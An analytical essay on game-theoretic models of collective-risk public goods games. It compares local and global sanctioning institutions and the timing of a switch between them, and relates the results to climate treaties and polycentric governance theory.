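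Local institutions depend on a single punisher being enough to found one. If a group of four needed two, ten punishers in the population would produce an expected fine of only 0.008, compared with 0.083 in the baseline model. A lone punisher could no longer achieve anything, and it would take 39 punishers, up from 13, for the expected fine to exceed the cost of contributing. That is still fewer than the 50 that a global institution with the same 50% threshold would need.

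Vasconcelos et al. and Sun et al. both kept the threshold at 25% when they compared local and global institutions. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li et al., 2026) comes closest to testing the threshold itself. Some players in its model pay extra for a protective service, which lowers the risk of collective failure for everyone in the group once enough members pay. Li, Li et al. required at least two payers because, with a threshold of one, a single newcomer could activate the protection.

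With that requirement, making the protection more effective did not help it spread when payers were very rare, because a payer then hardly ever met another. Effective protection could still sustain a stable mix of payers and defectors once there were enough payers. The model has no fines and only one level of institution, but the same reasoning applies to a global institution with 24 punishers. Raising its fine from 0.3 to 3 would not help it start, because nobody pays the fine until the 25th punisher joins.

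### Larger groups

As groups grow, a 25% threshold requires more founders in each group, and local institutions become more like a global one. The following calculation keeps the population at 100 and the fine at 0.3:

| Players in a group | Founders needed | Chance that a defector's group has an institution, with 10 punishers in the population | Punishers needed for the expected fine to exceed the cost of contributing |
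|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 27.6% | 13 |
| 8 | 2 | 14.7% | 17 |
| 12 | 3 | 8.0% | 19 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.1% | 21 |
| 100 | 25 | 0% | 25 |

The local advantage shrinks as groups get larger, quickly at first. Increasing group size from four to eight removes a third of the difference between 13 and 25 punishers. Some advantage remains even in groups of 20, because punishers are spread unevenly and a few groups have enough of them by chance. The two designs are identical when one group includes everyone.

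Vasconcelos and colleagues tested group size in the full model, with cooperators, punishers and defectors all present. They found a significant local advantage over a wide range of sizes, and for any given size, local institutions achieved more at low risk. The advantage was greatest with many small groups. This is good evidence that the result isn't limited to groups of four, although it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the founding threshold. In groups larger than four, a 25% threshold requires at least two founders, so the test also shows that local institutions can do better even when a single punisher can't start one.

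Pacheco and colleagues report that even without sanctions, players in larger groups need to perceive a higher risk before they cooperate. With a contribution threshold of 75% and a very large population, the critical risk rises from 0.225 in groups of four to about 0.31 in groups of eight and 0.49 in groups of 20. A risk of 0.2 is therefore just below the critical level for groups of four but far below it for groups of 20. Comparisons of institutions across group sizes should also vary the risk, because otherwise the institutions in larger groups may look worse only because the game is harder.

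### Random changes of strategy

Mutation supplies the punishers who keep local institutions going, so the baseline mutation rate of 1% could bias the comparison in their favor. But Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the rate from zero to 5% at a risk of 0.3 and found that a higher rate helps the global institution too.

A higher mutation rate helps the global institution by making its founding threshold of 25 punishers easier to reach. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% increases the average number of punishers from about six to about 19, and ordinary fluctuations around 19 will often reach 25.

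Sun and colleagues raised the mutation rate further and found that group achievement peaked, then fell to a level that no longer depended on the incentives. At that point players choose almost at random. Two of the three strategies involve contributing, so random players contribute two-thirds of the time, and 59.3% of groups of four meet their threshold. Group achievement must approach this figure under both local and global institutions, so the difference between them disappears.

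In the headline result, groups with local institutions succeed 56.6% of the time at a risk of 0.2 and a mutation rate of 1%. By the same calculation, this is slightly less often than if players chose at random among the three strategies. If they chose at random between only cooperating and defecting, they would succeed 31.3% of the time, so merely having a third strategy can help a lot when mutation is frequent.

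It is hard to say what mutation rate is realistic. In the model, a mutation is a decision that ignores payoffs, such as a government joining an enforcement scheme for unrelated domestic reasons. Such decisions probably happen, but local institutions depend on them continuing after others have stopped paying.

Sun and colleagues also varied the strength of selection, which determines how reliably players copy those who earn more. This changed the level of group achievement, but rewards still did better than fines in every version where they had done so at the baseline strength.

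### Fines that cost money

In the 2013 model, a small tax can pay for fines worth 30 times as much, whether one punisher faces three defectors or 25 face 75, which helps both designs. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the tax and the fine separately in a version with only punishers and defectors, but they didn't make the fine depend on the tax. Punishers disappeared when the tax was too high, especially if the fine was small.

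In one version of Sun and colleagues' model, an institution multiplies the taxes paid in a group by a fixed factor and divides the result equally among the group's defectors as a fine. If the factor is three and a group has one punisher and three defectors, each defector is fined 0.03, a tenth of the original fine. In a group of four, the fine exceeds the 0.1 a player saves by defecting only if there is one defector and at least two punishers, and such a group already has the three contributors it needs.

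In the example population of 50 cooperators, 10 punishers and 40 defectors, the expected local fine falls from 0.083 to 0.018. If the other 90 players all defect, it falls to 0.010. Funded fines can still discourage a few remaining defectors, but they are too weak to start cooperation.

The simulation results are consistent with this. Sun and colleagues found that group achievement was close to zero when local institutions could spend only twice the taxes they collected, whether the institutions punished, rewarded or did both. A global institution with the same limit did no better at a risk of 0.2. Raising the limit helped, mainly when most of the money went to rewards.

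Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that local institutions outperform a global one at every level of risk, with either fixed or funded incentives. For funded fines, the conclusion is much less secure. In their equations, even a global institution spends in each group only the taxes paid by that group's own members. It therefore does nothing until it has 25 founders and then fines defectors exactly as local institutions would, so its fines can never be larger than theirs.

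A real global fund could move money to where the defectors are. With 25 punishers, 70 cooperators and 5 defectors, and taxes again multiplied by three, a pooled fund can fine each defector 0.45. Under local institutions, the expected fine is only 0.065, because most of the money is in groups with nobody to punish. With 25 punishers and 75 defectors, pooling makes almost no difference, and the fine is about 0.03 either way. Pooling would therefore help a global institution protect cooperation much more than it would help start it. Sun and colleagues' comparison leaves out this advantage.

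Their descriptions of the results are also hard to reconcile with the equations. At a risk of 0.35 and a multiplier of three, they write that the population stays close to full defection under local punishment, but spends most of its time close to full cooperation and some of it close to full defection under global punishment. This reverses the overall conclusion, and it is implausible if global fines are never larger than local ones. Anyone relying on the funded version should rerun it, preferably with a fund that can move money between groups.

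The same paper reports a more striking result for fixed incentives. At a risk of 0.2, local institutions that reward contributors achieve 99.87%, compared with 56.6% for those that fine defectors. This is because a founder's own reward more than covers its costs. A rewarder pays 0.13 in contribution and tax and receives 0.3, even if everyone else in the group defects. In a group where everyone contributes, one tax payment of 0.03 can release rewards worth 1.2. Founding an institution is then no longer a sacrifice, which removes the second-order problem. Sun and colleagues themselves suggest that rewards may do well because the founders benefit from them.

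With a global institution, rewards achieve only 0.07%, the same as fines. Giving every contributor 0.3 changes the payoff differences in the same way as taking 0.3 from every defector, and 25 players have to pay before either takes effect.

Garrido and colleagues, whose local institutions can spend only twice the taxes they collect, compared fines with rewards and with voting between the two:

| Type of local institution | Risk at which half the groups succeed |
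|---|---|
| None | about 0.755 |
| Fines only | about 0.695 |
| Rewards only | about 0.675 |
| Founders vote on fines or rewards | about 0.640 |

Voting roughly doubles the small improvement from fines. A majority of founders decides how to spend the money, and a tie splits it equally between fines and rewards. Voting does better because cooperation can begin with a rise in either rewarders or punishers. In simulations that began near full defection at a risk of 0.8, rises led by punishers were about a fifth as common as rises led by rewarders.

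These results support having local institutions rather than none, but they don't show that local institutions do better than a global one, because the comparison didn't include a global one. They also suggest that local fines have a large effect in the 2013 model partly because one small tax can pay for several large fines.

### An authority that already exists

In the 2013 model, institutions exist only if players choose to found them. If an authority already existed and fined every defector 0.3, defectors would survive only through mutation, at about 2% of players, and more than 99% of groups would succeed even at a risk of 0.2.

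Payoffs would be the same whether this authority was global or consisted of a permanent local body in every group, because every defector would face the same fine. The difference between the designs in the 2013 model therefore comes entirely from how institutions form and survive. The model gives no reason to think that an established global authority enforces rules less effectively than established local ones, or that breaking up a global authority would be wise.

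He, Chen and Szolnoki (2018) studied a central authority of this kind in *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma*. Their players sit on a grid, belong to five overlapping groups of five, and draw on a shared resource that contributions replenish. An outside body monitors them and fines defectors 1.6 times the cost of contributing. Cooperators can also pay to report defectors, but no player pays for the monitoring or for imposing the fines.

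In one setting, where fines depended only on monitoring, raising the probability of detection from 0.739 to 0.740 was enough to turn a mix of cooperators and defectors into a population of cooperators. At 0.740, a defector's expected loss was about 1.2 times the cost of contributing. Central sanctions can work in this model once someone else provides them. However, the model has neither a contribution threshold nor a local alternative, so it differs too much from the 2013 game to show whether central sanctions would work better than local ones.

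An existing authority also needs enough money. With the small fixed budgets that Góis and colleagues studied, rewards worked better at low risk, and fines worked slightly better at high risk. The best policy was to reward contributors until half the population cooperated and then switch to fines. At low risk, switching too late did much less harm than switching too early.

Góis and colleagues acknowledge that players might behave differently if they had to decide whether to fund the institution, because it might then not exist. It is reasonable to assume that players have this choice for a new treaty among sovereign states, but not for a national regulator that can already collect taxes or a new rule that an existing international body can enforce.

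### Risk that responds to cooperation

The 2013 model also fixes the perceived risk throughout each run, so it stays the same whether every group fails or every group succeeds. This matters because the local advantage is largest at a risk of 0.2, and a population that keeps failing might not continue to believe the risk is so low.

In *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, Pacheco and Santos (2024) let the perceived risk fall as more groups succeed. Their population contains 40 rich and 160 poor players, who meet in groups of six. On average, 84% of groups succeeded, even though the perceived risk was below 10% most of the time. A fixed risk would have had to exceed 25% to achieve the same success rate. When cooperation weakens, the perceived risk rises and gives players a stronger reason to contribute again.

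In their main setting, the perceived risk is the square root of the share of groups that fail. Under this rule, a very large population playing the four-player game without institutions would have a tipping point at about 21% cooperators. A population that starts above that point would settle at about 86% cooperators, with 90% of groups succeeding and a perceived risk of about 0.32. Sanctions of either kind would have much less left to improve than at a fixed risk of 0.2.

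That relief depends on players noticing failure and responding to it. Pacheco and Santos note that there are no data on how perceived risk changes between very low and very high levels of cooperation, so they had to choose the shape of the relationship. They also tested a point of no return, a success rate below which players see no purpose in cooperating and behave as if the risk were zero. Average success changed little until that point was set above about 60%.

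Feedback doesn't always lead a population to cooperate. In the model by Wang and colleagues, full defection stays stable even at maximum risk, although in some settings more starting points lead to a cooperative state. The population is infinite and has no mutation, so it cannot move from one state to the other by chance.

In the model by Li and colleagues, each additional defector raises the chance of failure in their own group. None of these three papers compares local with global sanctions, so it is unknown how much of the local advantage would remain if perceived risk responded to failure. The calculation above suggests that much of it could disappear in populations that react quickly, while populations that underestimate the danger for a long time would stay closer to the 2013 result.

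### Losses that stay within the group

The assumptions so far affect how institutions form or how strongly players want to avoid a loss. Both versions of the 2013 model also make a more basic assumption about who suffers that loss. A group that meets its own target is safe even if every other group fails.

Countries in a successful regional climate agreement still suffer from emissions elsewhere, and countries outside it benefit from its cuts. The model instead confines losses to the group. This is the largest gap between the model and a global problem, because confining losses also makes cooperation advantageous under the model's copying rule.

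In the example population, cooperators' groups succeed about three times as often as defectors' groups. Players who compare average payoffs can see part of this benefit, and if the risk is high enough, it outweighs the cost of cooperating.

Now suppose the whole population shares one target of 75 contributors, and everyone faces the same risk if the population misses it. Cooperators and defectors then always succeed or fail together. Without fines, a defector earns exactly 0.1 more than a cooperator in every possible mix of the two, whether the risk is 0.2 or 1, so the risk no longer gives anyone a reason to copy a cooperator.

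Without an incentive from the risk of loss, fines alone would have to make cooperation worthwhile. Local institutions would then need at least 13 punishers, about twice the six that mutation sustains on average. In the original model, six are often enough because the risk of loss also gives players a reason to cooperate.

Local institutions would probably still start more easily than a global one, since the risk of loss does little to help either start when almost everyone defects. But they would be much worse at sustaining cooperation than they are in the 2013 model. A global institution would still deter defectors whenever it had 25 punishers, because its fine of 0.3 is large enough without the risk of loss. The advantage of local institutions could therefore be much smaller, and both designs could fail most of the time. Neither Vasconcelos and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested a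 shared target.

A shared loss would also let whole groups free-ride. If one group sets up an institution and makes its members contribute, every other group benefits without sanctioning its own members. In the 2013 model, a group without an institution gains nothing from its neighbours' efforts, so it can't free-ride on them.

Part of the problem comes from the copying rule. A player who could work out the effect of their own contribution would still see a reason to pay when exactly 74 of the other 99 players do. A government with good advisers might reason like this, although with so many parties it would rarely expect its contribution to be decisive.

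In *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods*, Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues (2020) studied this difference between calculating and copying. Players can stay outside all coalitions, or join and then either cooperate or defect. Members keep part of the benefit their coalitions produce, and the rest reaches everyone, including outsiders. With a single coalition, players who only compared average payoffs tended not to cooperate. With many overlapping coalitions, membership and cooperation rose, and these players behaved much more like players who could calculate the effect of their choices. In smaller coalitions, cooperators' earnings reflect the benefits of cooperating.

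This is the closest available test of what happens when benefits cross group boundaries, and it favours many small coalitions over one large one. But the model has no fines, so it can't show where to place sanctions, and its members usually keep some benefit for themselves. If they kept none, a rational player would join and contribute only if their own share of the extra public benefit exceeded the combined cost of contributing and membership. For most countries cutting emissions, that share is small unless the cuts also bring local benefits such as cleaner air.

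## Deciding whether and when to add a global institution

A few parties can set up a local institution, while a global one fines every defector once it exists. Parties could therefore start with local sanctions and add global ones later. This would be most useful where benefits cross group boundaries and whole groups can free-ride.

Karatayev, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) modelled this sequence for climate agreements in *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation*.

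### A model with two levels

The base version of the model has 144 players in eight regions of 18. A player represents a country, or a state within one, and a region represents a bloc such as the European Union. Each player makes either deep or mild emission cuts, and those who make deep cuts are called mitigators. Mitigating has a net cost, c, which is its cost minus its benefits to the region and the world.

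Mitigators also support sanctions. A local agreement needs a quorum of 50% of its region (nine players) and fines only that region's non-mitigators. A global agreement needs 50% of all players (72) and fines non-mitigators everywhere. Sanctions strengthen gradually as more players mitigate, from 12% of full strength when 40% mitigate to 50% at the quorum and 88% when 60% mitigate.

Let A be the strength of the sanctions in force, from 0 to 1. If mitigators pay only for sanctions that take effect, the payoffs are:

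- Mitigator: −c − A × s
- Non-mitigator: −A × F

Mitigating is the better choice when A is greater than c ÷ (F − s), where F is the full fine and s is what full sanctions cost each mitigator, for instance in lost trade. With the contribution (c = 0.1), tax (s = 0.03) and fine (F = 0.3) from the 2013 model, sanctions would need at least 37% of their full strength.

Players copy higher earners much as in the 2013 model, but only within their own region. Regions can therefore stay different for a long time, which was impossible in the 2013 model because groups formed afresh from one mixed population. Players also decide at random 5% of the time, which represents events such as a climate disaster or an energy crisis.

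Mitigators start by seeking local agreements and shift to a global one when the worldwide share of mitigators passes a set level, 40% in the base case. The shift is gradual, and it reverses if the share falls back.

This model has no collective-risk threshold, so no group loses its endowment for missing a target and a contribution is never decisive. Without sanctions, a non-mitigator therefore always earns c more than a mitigator, just as defectors stay ahead when a whole population shares one target. This means the model can't show at what perceived risk a sequence becomes worthwhile. Unlike the 2013 model, it does test whether local sanctions can spread when they are the only incentive to mitigate.

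### Why switching speeds up cooperation

In ten runs with only global agreements, mitigators never reached the quorum, so nobody paid a fine. Some regions gained mitigators by chance and then lost them again. With local agreements, a region that reached a majority by chance began to fine its remaining non-mitigators and stayed committed. Every region eventually did this, but each first had to reach a majority by chance.

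Half the players in an 18-player region are much more likely to mitigate by chance than half of all 144 players. If each player independently mitigated a fifth of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight regions had nine mitigators would be about 3%, while the chance of 72 worldwide would be less than one in ten trillion. Copying within regions makes it even more likely that a region reaches nine.

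Switching from local agreements to a global one at 40% more than doubled the rate at which players committed to mitigation. Karatayev and colleagues compared this sequence with local agreements alone in 100 runs. In every run, the sequence led 80% of players to mitigate sooner and achieved more total mitigation by step 625.

A rough calculation shows where a factor of two could come from. Suppose each of eight regions takes T steps on average to commit, independently of the others. The fourth region commits after about 0.63T, and the seventh, which takes the world past 80%, after about 1.72T. If a global agreement brought in the rest as soon as half the regions had committed, the world would pass 80% up to 2.7 times as fast, mostly because it would not have to wait for the last few regions.

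The model's time steps have no fixed length in years. A preprint of *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (2020) described outcomes "by year 60", but the published version counts only time steps and says that projecting the real pace would need a better account of how fast governments reconsider their policies. The model can help choose the share of mitigators at which to switch, but not the date.

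### Switching too early or too late

The equations show what goes wrong when a global institution is added at the wrong time. The table gives the strength of sanctions in two kinds of region as mitigation spreads, assuming that global sanctions work as well as local ones. The first figure is for a region where everyone already mitigates, and the second is for a region where nobody does.

| Players mitigating worldwide | Switch at 20% | Switch at 40% | Switch at 50% | Switch at 70% |
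|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% / 2% | 88% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 40% | 14% / 12% | 56% / 6% | 90% / 1% | 100% / 0% |
| 50% | 50% / 50% | 56% / 44% | 75% / 25% | 99% / 1% |
| 60% | 88% / 88% | 88% / 86% | 90% / 78% | 99% / 10% |

With a switch at 20%, mitigators give up their local sanctions long before a global agreement can replace them. Sanctions in committed regions fall to 14% of full strength, below the 37% needed in the example, so players there start to drop out. Once enough have left, effort returns to local agreements and the regions recover, but then they reach the same gap again. This fits the finding that a premature shift can keep mitigation low for a long time.

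With a switch at 70%, committed regions keep their protection, but uncommitted regions face almost no sanctions until well after a global agreement could have taken effect. In their supplement, Karatayev and colleagues varied the switching point and found that the greatest benefit came from switching as soon as a global agreement could be established, at about the 50% quorum. The base case switches slightly early, at 40%, and sanctions in committed regions dip to about 47% of full strength during the handover. That would still be enough in the example, but not if mitigation cost 50% more.

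Karatayev and colleagues found that switching earlier is better when agreements need a smaller quorum or when global sanctions are more effective. Switching improves most on local agreements alone when mitigation is expensive, sanctions are costly to impose, or players respond strongly to payoffs, because each of these makes a region less likely to commit by chance. It helps less when policy is more random, because regions then commit sooner without help.

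### Pursuing both levels at once

Parties could avoid the timing problem by seeking local and global agreements together from the start. Whether this is wise depends on how much they would lose if the attempt failed. In Karatayev and colleagues' model, mitigators pay a fraction f of their sanctioning costs even when no agreement takes effect. This could represent political capital spent on a bill that fails, or trade that a few countries lose by imposing sanctions alone.

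While no agreement is in force, a mitigator who tries to set up one kind of institution loses c + f × s, and one who tries to set up both loses up to c + 2 × f × s. With the values from the 2013 model and f at its maximum of 1, these losses are 0.13 and up to 0.16. Mitigators bear the extra loss when they are rarest, and they gain nothing from it because the global attempt is bound to fail at that stage.

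When f was low, pursuing agreements at both the local and global levels made little difference to total mitigation. The global attempt failed at first, and the local agreements later became redundant. At higher values of f, pursuing the two levels in sequence achieved more mitigation.

Karatayev and colleagues suggest some reasons to overlap local and global institutions anyway. Early global talks might make a later treaty easier to reach, or negotiators might not know what quorum a global agreement will need. They did not simulate these cases, but the second is a strong argument in practice, because a party that can't tell whether global sanctions will work has good reason to keep local ones until the global ones take effect.

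### Rival regions and large emitters

Some obstacles to mitigation lie within a region, and local agreements can overcome them. In one version of the model, mitigation starts out expensive and becomes cheaper as more of a region's players adopt it. This change in cost increased the benefit of switching by 19%, because the global agreement led regions where costs were still high to mitigate. But regions could also get past the expensive stage by themselves.

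A region that pays for deep cuts falls behind economically if its rival does not. Karatayev and colleagues added this effect to players' payoffs and found that it slowed local agreements disproportionately. Some regions in strong competition never adopted mitigation. A local agreement can fine only a region's own non-mitigators, not those in the rival region whose competition makes mitigation costly. A global agreement fines non-mitigators in both regions, so neither has to mitigate first and risk falling behind.

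The base model also treats all players as equal, whereas a few countries produce a large share of the world's emissions. In another version, the largest of the 144 players accounted for 28% of emissions on average, and larger emitters could count for more towards the quorum. If the quorum depended half on the number of mitigators and half on their share of emissions, the largest player would count as much as about 21 average players.

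Giving large emitters more weight made both local and global agreements form sooner, because either a majority of small emitters or a few large ones could establish them. When this weight was low, global-only efforts failed to reach 80% mitigation within 1,500 steps in most runs. When it was higher, global-only efforts could reach that level in a reasonable share of runs, although the sequence was still faster. Global agreements formed even faster when the largest emitters belonged to a group of only two or three, as in a summit between China and the United States.

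These results come from a version without rivalry. Karatayev and colleagues warn that the benefit of small summits might shrink or reverse if the largest emitters are economic rivals, as they often are. A small group of large emitters is therefore a promising place to start only if its members can agree to sanction each other.

### Contributors who won't pay for sanctions

The model has no second-order free-riders, because every mitigator supports sanctions and bears their cost. This rules out what happens in the 2013 model, where contributors who pay no tax replace the punishers.

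Switching from local institutions to a global one requires enough punishers, even when most players contribute. In the 2013 model at a risk of 0.2, local institutions can sustain a state in which 86 of the 100 players contribute but only about six are punishers. A global institution needs 25 punishers, so if these six moved their taxes there, the local fines would stop and no global fines would replace them.

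The number of contributors is therefore a dangerous signal for when to switch. It works in the model by Karatayev and colleagues because every contributor is also an enforcer. In a real agreement, negotiators would do better to count the parties that have committed to paying for global enforcement. They could also require members of the local agreements to support sanctions, which would make real agreements more like the model.

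### One treaty or several

Economists have used a different method to study a related question: how many countries a treaty can hold when no outside authority can compel them. Such treaties are called self-enforcing, and each member must prefer staying to leaving. Members usually punish a country that leaves or cheats by cutting their own emissions less, rather than by imposing fines.

*International environmental agreements with asymmetric countries* (Hagen and Eisenack, 2014) compares one treaty with two. Suppose each country that cuts emissions pays 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. No country would do this alone, but four would do it together, because each pays 3.5 and receives 4. If one leaves, the other three stop cutting, because each would pay 3.5 and receive only 3. The country that left then gets nothing, so it prefers to stay.

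A fifth member would make the treaty unstable. It could leave, knowing that the other four would keep cutting emissions, and receive 4 without cutting its own instead of a net 1.5. One treaty therefore holds exactly four countries and collapses if any of them leaves. Two separate treaties can hold four each, which doubles the number of countries that cut emissions. A member of either gets 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, but would get only 4 if it left, because its own treaty would collapse.

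Here each cut is worth the same however many others are made. Hagen and Eisenack also consider the case where the benefit of further cuts declines. The members of each treaty then have a total amount of abatement that they consider worthwhile, and they count the other treaty's cuts towards that total. If the ten members of one treaty want a total of 4 units and the eight members of another want 3.75, the ten supply all 4 and the eight do nothing. The second treaty adds no abatement because its members free-ride as a group.

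Their later article, *Climate Clubs versus Single Coalitions* (2019), allowed any number of treaties among countries that all differ. It found the same dividing line:

- If each extra tonne of emissions does the same damage, and countries gain less from each extra tonne they emit, several treaties bring in more countries and reduce emissions.
- If damage per tonne rises with total emissions, and countries gain the same from every tonne, several stable treaties can't coexist.
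- If both relationships are nonlinear, several treaties can still reduce emissions.

A collective-risk game with one shared target would be an extreme case of declining benefits, because contributions beyond the target bring no benefit. If there were several treaties, the members of each might then wait for the members of the others to reach the target.

Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, similarly found that when countries interact repeatedly, two regional agreements can sustain more cooperating countries than one global treaty, and can leave some countries better off and none worse off. They assumed that each additional unit of emission cuts brings the same benefit, and that only the other members of a cheater's own agreement punish it.

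Punishment is difficult in a repeated game because it hurts the punishers too. With the same costs and benefits as before, suppose a member of a four-country treaty cheats once. The other three stop cutting for one period while the cheater makes amends by cutting alone. Each punisher then receives 1, more than the 0.5 it would get by resuming cooperation at once, so the threat is credible. In a five-country treaty, resuming cooperation at once would give each punisher 1.5, so they would prefer to forgive. Each treaty is therefore again limited to four members, and two treaties can again include eight countries.

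But this limit applies only if every member punishes. If a global treaty of any size named three members to punish each cheater, those three would still prefer to carry out the punishment, and the cheater would lose as much as before. The threat would deter any country that valued the next period at least 83% as much as the present one. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) shows that a treaty that includes every country and cuts emissions efficiently can hold if countries are patient enough, even when they can choose any level of emissions. Much of the apparent advantage of regional treaties thus comes from limiting who punishes, which a global treaty can also do.

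Dividing countries among many small treaties also limits how much they cut. *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* showed that coalitions of two or three can last if members value the next period at least half as much as the present one. But each coalition considers only its own members' benefits, so a country in a coalition of three cuts only three times as much as it would alone. If 30 identical countries all joined coalitions of three, they would cut three times as much in total as without any agreement, but only a tenth of what would be best for all 30 together.

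Differences between countries complicate the choice further. Osmani and Tol found in *The Case of Two Self-Enforcing International Agreements for Environmental Protection* (2010) that two treaties worked far better than one when there were few countries and damage was high. In their simulations, two treaties did better than one if the first consisted of countries with low benefits and high costs from cutting emissions, but worse if it consisted of countries with high benefits and low costs. This casts doubt on the idea of starting with the keenest countries. Karatayev and colleagues did not test that idea, since mitigation costs in their base model are the same for everyone.

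Whether a large treaty can last also depends on how much foresight countries are assumed to have. In the four-country example, a country considering whether to leave assumes that nobody will follow it. Vosooghi studied countries that predict the consequences of their membership decisions and found that much larger coalitions could last. In the example, a treaty of eight gives each member 4.5. If one left, others would follow until only four remained, and the first to leave would end up with 4. A country that foresaw this would stay, so one treaty could hold as many countries as two treaties of four.

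In both the treaty models and the model by Karatayev and colleagues, small agreements are easier to sustain than large ones when countries respond only to immediate gains. The models differ on whether small agreements must come first. In the treaty models, patient or farsighted countries can sustain a large agreement without building smaller ones beforehand. Players who copy whoever earns more can't do this, because they don't look ahead. How closely governments resemble either kind of player probably matters more to the choice than any of the numerical settings.

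### Growing from many groups to one

The move from local to global institutions can be gradual. In the 2020 coalition model by Vasconcelos and colleagues, coalitions grow as participation rises. They can stay small until more than half of the population has joined, then merge into one as participation becomes universal. Contributions can continue after the merger, but the model fixes in advance how coalitions grow, whereas real coalitions would have to agree to merge.

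Groups that are free to choose their own governance may not move steadily towards one authority. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) reports ten simulations in which 30 agents repeatedly decided how to organise their governance. At least two groups of three to seven members were present in 117 of the 200 periods observed, and every simulation had such periods. No simulation settled into a lasting structure. Authority became concentrated, those at the centre exploited it, members left, and new groups formed. Those at the centre also kept most of the gains from organising.

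In the model by Karatayev and colleagues, nobody can abuse a global agreement, so players have no reason to leave one because of abuse. If abuse is a real danger, parties that dismantle their local institutions after switching to a global one lose their best alternative to it.

### When each arrangement makes sense

Local sanctions alone are a reasonable choice when each group keeps most of the benefit of its own contributions and does not compete closely with groups that contribute less, because other groups' failures then do it little harm. They may also be the best available option when too few parties will pay for global enforcement, even if many contribute to the shared goal.

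Going straight to a global institution makes sense when the support it needs already exists, for example when a funded authority is in place or a few large parties can meet the quorum together. It is also worth trying when rivalry is so strong that no group will act before its competitors do, since local agreements might then never begin.

Starting with local institutions and adding a global one later makes the most sense when benefits cross borders and some groups could reach a majority soon but the world as a whole could not. Parties can agree in advance on when to add the global institution, which should be once there are enough firm commitments to fund and apply its sanctions. Local sanctions should stay in force until the global ones work. Keeping both for a while costs more, but by then there are more parties to share the cost, and a gap in enforcement could undo the progress that made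 the global institution possible.

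## What polycentric governance theory claims and how much of it the model shows

If local sanctions stayed in force beneath a global institution, the arrangement would be polycentric, with many centres of decision at more than one scale. The 2013 paper also presents its simpler result, in which local institutions work alone, as support for polycentric governance. Theorists of polycentric governance want small bodies to play a large part, but mostly for reasons that are not in the 2013 model.

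### From city government to shared resources

*Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of polycentricity to a 1951 book by Michael Polanyi. The idea entered political science through a dispute about American metropolitan areas, which typically had many cities, counties and special districts. Reformers who saw this as chaos wanted to merge them into one government.

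Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961) that formally independent governments can still work as a system. These governments may compete, sign contracts, cooperate or turn to a third party to settle disputes. Whether they do so in a particular place is a question of fact, and the article does not assume that many governments are better than one.

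Much of the argument concerns whether the size of a community fits the problem it has to handle. A playground matters to a neighbourhood, so a city of three million is too large to plan it well. Pasadena had severe smog but could not control it, because the polluted air extended far beyond the city's boundaries. Counties set up pollution control districts, and when those also proved too small, the state of California took on a growing role.

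Pollution also shows a weakness of having many governments. A city that makes its firms cut pollution puts them at a disadvantage against firms in neighbouring cities, so each city excuses its inaction by pointing to the others. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that when communities share the costs and benefits unevenly, some organization must be able to deal with the whole problem, using sanctions if necessary. Polycentric theory has therefore allowed for higher-level enforcement from the start.

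Elinor Ostrom and others tested parts of the theory on police departments. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) reports that they never found a large department that provided direct services to citizens better than smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. This is good evidence against merging police departments just to simplify jurisdictions, but patrols mostly benefit the places that pay for them, so they are an easier case for local governance than smog.

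In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom looked for features shared by long-lasting arrangements for managing irrigation systems, pastures and forests. In these arrangements, the people who watch for rule-breaking are usually users of the resource or answer to its users. Penalties tend to start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence. Where the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies are part of larger ones.

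The closest field evidence for local sanctions comes from 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries. Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, reports that forests were in better condition where the local group regularly monitored and sanctioned rule-breakers, regardless of the group's level of social capital, dependence on the forest or formal organisation. The association may not be causal, since groups with healthy forests may have more reason to guard them. The study also compared groups by how often they enforced their rules, not by whether enforcement was local or central.

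### Why local action might help with a global problem

A stable climate is much harder to protect than a forest, because the benefit of each emission cut spreads across the world. Ostrom argued that smaller bodies should act anyway, partly because many cuts also bring local benefits. Insulation lowers heating bills, and less traffic means cleaner air. A city may find such measures worthwhile even if no other city follows.

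Small bodies can also try different policies and learn from the results. Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, gives the example of London's congestion charge, which Stockholm and Milan later copied. Such lessons are of limited use to a city that lacks the authority to apply them. New York's mayor proposed a similar charge, but the state legislature blocked it.

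Trust is the other main part of the argument. People are more willing to contribute if they believe others are contributing too, and Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), gives trust a central role in solving social dilemmas. Cole argues that trust grows through repeated, often informal contact, and that a large annual summit provides too little of it. Cole's example is a working group that the United States and China set up in April 2013. It began with an agreement on hydrofluorocarbons, which mattered little to either economy, and in November 2014 the two presidents announced national emission targets.

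That sequence fits the theory, but one case can't show that the meetings produced the agreement, and the targets were only pledges. Cole also doubted that trust would grow quickly enough for the world to avoid the need for much adaptation.

Cole cited the 2013 sanctioning paper among the works that favour action below the global level, but wrote that nobody had given sufficient reasons to expect better results from a polycentric approach. The paper does supply a reason, though it differs from Cole's because the paper's players have no way to talk to or trust one another.

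### Which mechanisms the 2013 model contains

McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, refers to a definition of polycentric governance that covers structure, process and outcome. The 2013 model has part of the structure and very little of the process:

| Mechanism | What it is supposed to do | In the 2013 model? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent centres | Let some groups act before others are ready | Yes |
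| Several scales | Match each problem to a body of the right size | No. Institutions are all local or there is one global institution |
| Local sanctions | Deter rule-breakers and reassure everyone else | Deterrence only |
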